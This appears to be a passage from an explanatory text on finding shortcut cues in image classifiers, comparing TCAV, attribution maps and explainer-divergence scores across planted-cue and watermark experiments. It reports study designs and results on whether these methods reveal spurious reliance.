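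Concept-based methods instead start with a named concept and test how the network responds to it. For TCAV, the user supplies images that show a concept, such as stripes, and trains a linear classifier to separate the network's activations on them from its activations on other images, which gives a direction for the concept. The TCAV score for a class is the share of its images for which a small step in that direction raises the class score. TCAV can rank any list of concepts, but it can only detect a shortcut if the user includes it in the list.

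### Testing the searches with planted cues

Researchers can test a search by planting a cue in the training images and checking whether the search recovers it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with networks that estimated age group from a hand X-ray, graded knee arthritis, or recognised dog breeds. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the images of one class.

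The researchers first tested whether a network relied on a cue by adding it to images that the network hadn't assigned to the cue's associated class. If more than 85% of these images switched to that class, they called the network spurious. In a normal network, fewer than 10% switched for any of the cues.

They then computed four kinds of attribution map: the plain gradient; SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image; integrated gradients, which accumulates gradients as a blank image is changed into the actual one; and guided backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back through the network. The table shows how similar the maps for tagged images were to a map that highlighted only the tag. A score of 1 means the two maps are identical.

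| Method | Hands, spurious network | Hands, normal network | Dogs, spurious network | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they also highlighted it when the network ignored it. For dogs, the plain gradient highlighted the tag slightly more in the normal network. None of the methods worked reliably for the blurred background.

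TCAV gave fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers included them in the list of concepts, but it had difficulty with the blur even when that was listed too. When the list contained only ordinary medical concepts, the researchers could not use TCAV to tell the spurious networks from the normal ones.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants knew about the possible shortcuts. The only group whose median rating for a spurious network was below the midpoint knew what to look for and had TCAV scores, and its median was 2. Among people who had no warning, those with SmoothGrad maps or TCAV scores gave the spurious network a median of 3 and the normal one a median of 4, while those with no explanation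 gave both a median of 4. The explanations may have made the unwarned participants more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that the similarity scores are hard to interpret. In one check, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure of detecting a known cue, close to the 1.000 for ideal maps. They instead trained a classifier to predict from one explanation whether it came from a spurious or a normal network. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so anything higher means the explanations contain some information about the shortcut.

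For each planted cue, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks on images of simple shapes, and kept 30 of each for testing. Their classifier was 72% to 83% accurate with heat maps and 80% to 89% accurate with influential examples, the training images that most affected an output. Heat maps gave accuracies of 84% to 90% even for images without the cue, if the images belonged to the class where the cue had been planted.

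These results show that explanations can contain evidence that people don't see, so the failures in Adebayo and colleagues' study happened partly because people misread the maps. But the results don't provide a way to find an unknown cue. The classifier was trained on 70 spurious networks that all relied on the same cue as the networks it was tested on, so a tester would have to know the cue to produce the training data. Comparing a network with reference networks has the same limitation.

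### Watermarks that were only noise

The highlighted tags in normal networks raise the question of what attribution maps respond to. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this by training convolutional networks under three conditions, using 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In the first condition, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made it a shortcut. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it was uninformative noise. The third had no watermarks.

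The networks trained with the shortcut had an average AUC of 0.92 on test images with the same correlation, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. Those trained with uninformative watermarks stayed at about 0.89 on every test set. Evidently, only the first group relied on the watermark to tell dogs from cats.

Clark and colleagues then computed attribution maps for the same test photographs with and without the watermark, using five methods, including LRP with the settings from the horse study. They divided the average importance in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. The ratio was about 2 with the watermark and about 1 without it, regardless of how the network had been trained. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio across all networks. Whether the watermark had been a shortcut or noise during training explained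 only 2% to 3%. An edge-detection filter, which involves no trained network, also highlighted the watermark.

The attribution methods responded mainly to what stood out in the picture, and some were also affected by how the software encoded brightness. When the researchers coded black as 1 and white as 0, the images looked the same and the networks trained equally well, but one of the two LRP variants, with its original settings, now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it. The weighted sum of pixels shows how this can happen. If white is 1, a white pixel with weight w has a share of w × 1 = w. Reversing the codes changes neither the picture nor the classifier's output, but the weight becomes −w, with an added constant, and the white pixel's share becomes −w × 0 = 0.

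An attribution map that gives high importance to an uninformative watermark may still describe the classifier's calculation correctly. Suppose one pixel contains the useful signal plus the watermark, and a neighbouring pixel contains only the watermark. The best classifier subtracts the second pixel from the first, so the second pixel has a large weight although it carries no information about the class. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. An attribution map would highlight it, but the classifier doesn't rely on the watermark, because adding the watermark changes both pixels equally and leaves the output the same.

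Suppression can't explain the results for the networks trained without watermarks, where the watermark received the highest importance. Part of that importance may be real, since the watermark lowered these networks' AUC from 0.90 on clean images to 0.85 on images where it was more common on dogs. The comparison between shortcut and noise is stronger evidence, because the watermark barely affected the networks trained with noise. Clark and colleagues tested only one type of network and ignored whether a pixel raised or lowered the score. Maps that keep the sign might separate the two cases better.

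These findings suggest that LRP would probably have highlighted the visible watermark in the horse photographs even if it had been evenly distributed between the classes. The maps identified a good candidate, and its uneven distribution made it suspicious, but neither established that the classifier relied on it.

OSCAR is partly protected against this problem, because a conspicuous feature should affect the maps of all three networks. But if the three rankings correlate at 0.8 with one another only because all the networks favour the same conspicuous regions, the partial correlation is still (0.8 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) = 0.44. The fall in OSCAR's values as the training data became more balanced is therefore better evidence of a shortcut than any single high value.

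### What a person still has to decide

A search can give a tester a region, a group of images or a unit to examine. The tester then has to work out which image property it corresponds to, which is hard if the property is a slight blur or a difference between scanners. The tester also has to find a way to change only that property to measure the classifier's reliance on it.

Someone who knows the subject then has to judge whether the cue is a shortcut. Clark and colleagues point out that a classifier learns any stable association equally well, whatever produced it, and that attribution methods can't distinguish the causes. A photographer who now takes mostly pictures of dogs may photograph more cats next year, so a classifier shouldn't rely on the photographer's watermark to recognize dogs. But a genetic condition might cause both the symptoms that lead to a diagnosis and a visible change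 in a brain scan. The change doesn't cause the symptoms, yet it may predict the diagnosis equally well in another hospital, so developers may want the classifier to rely on it.
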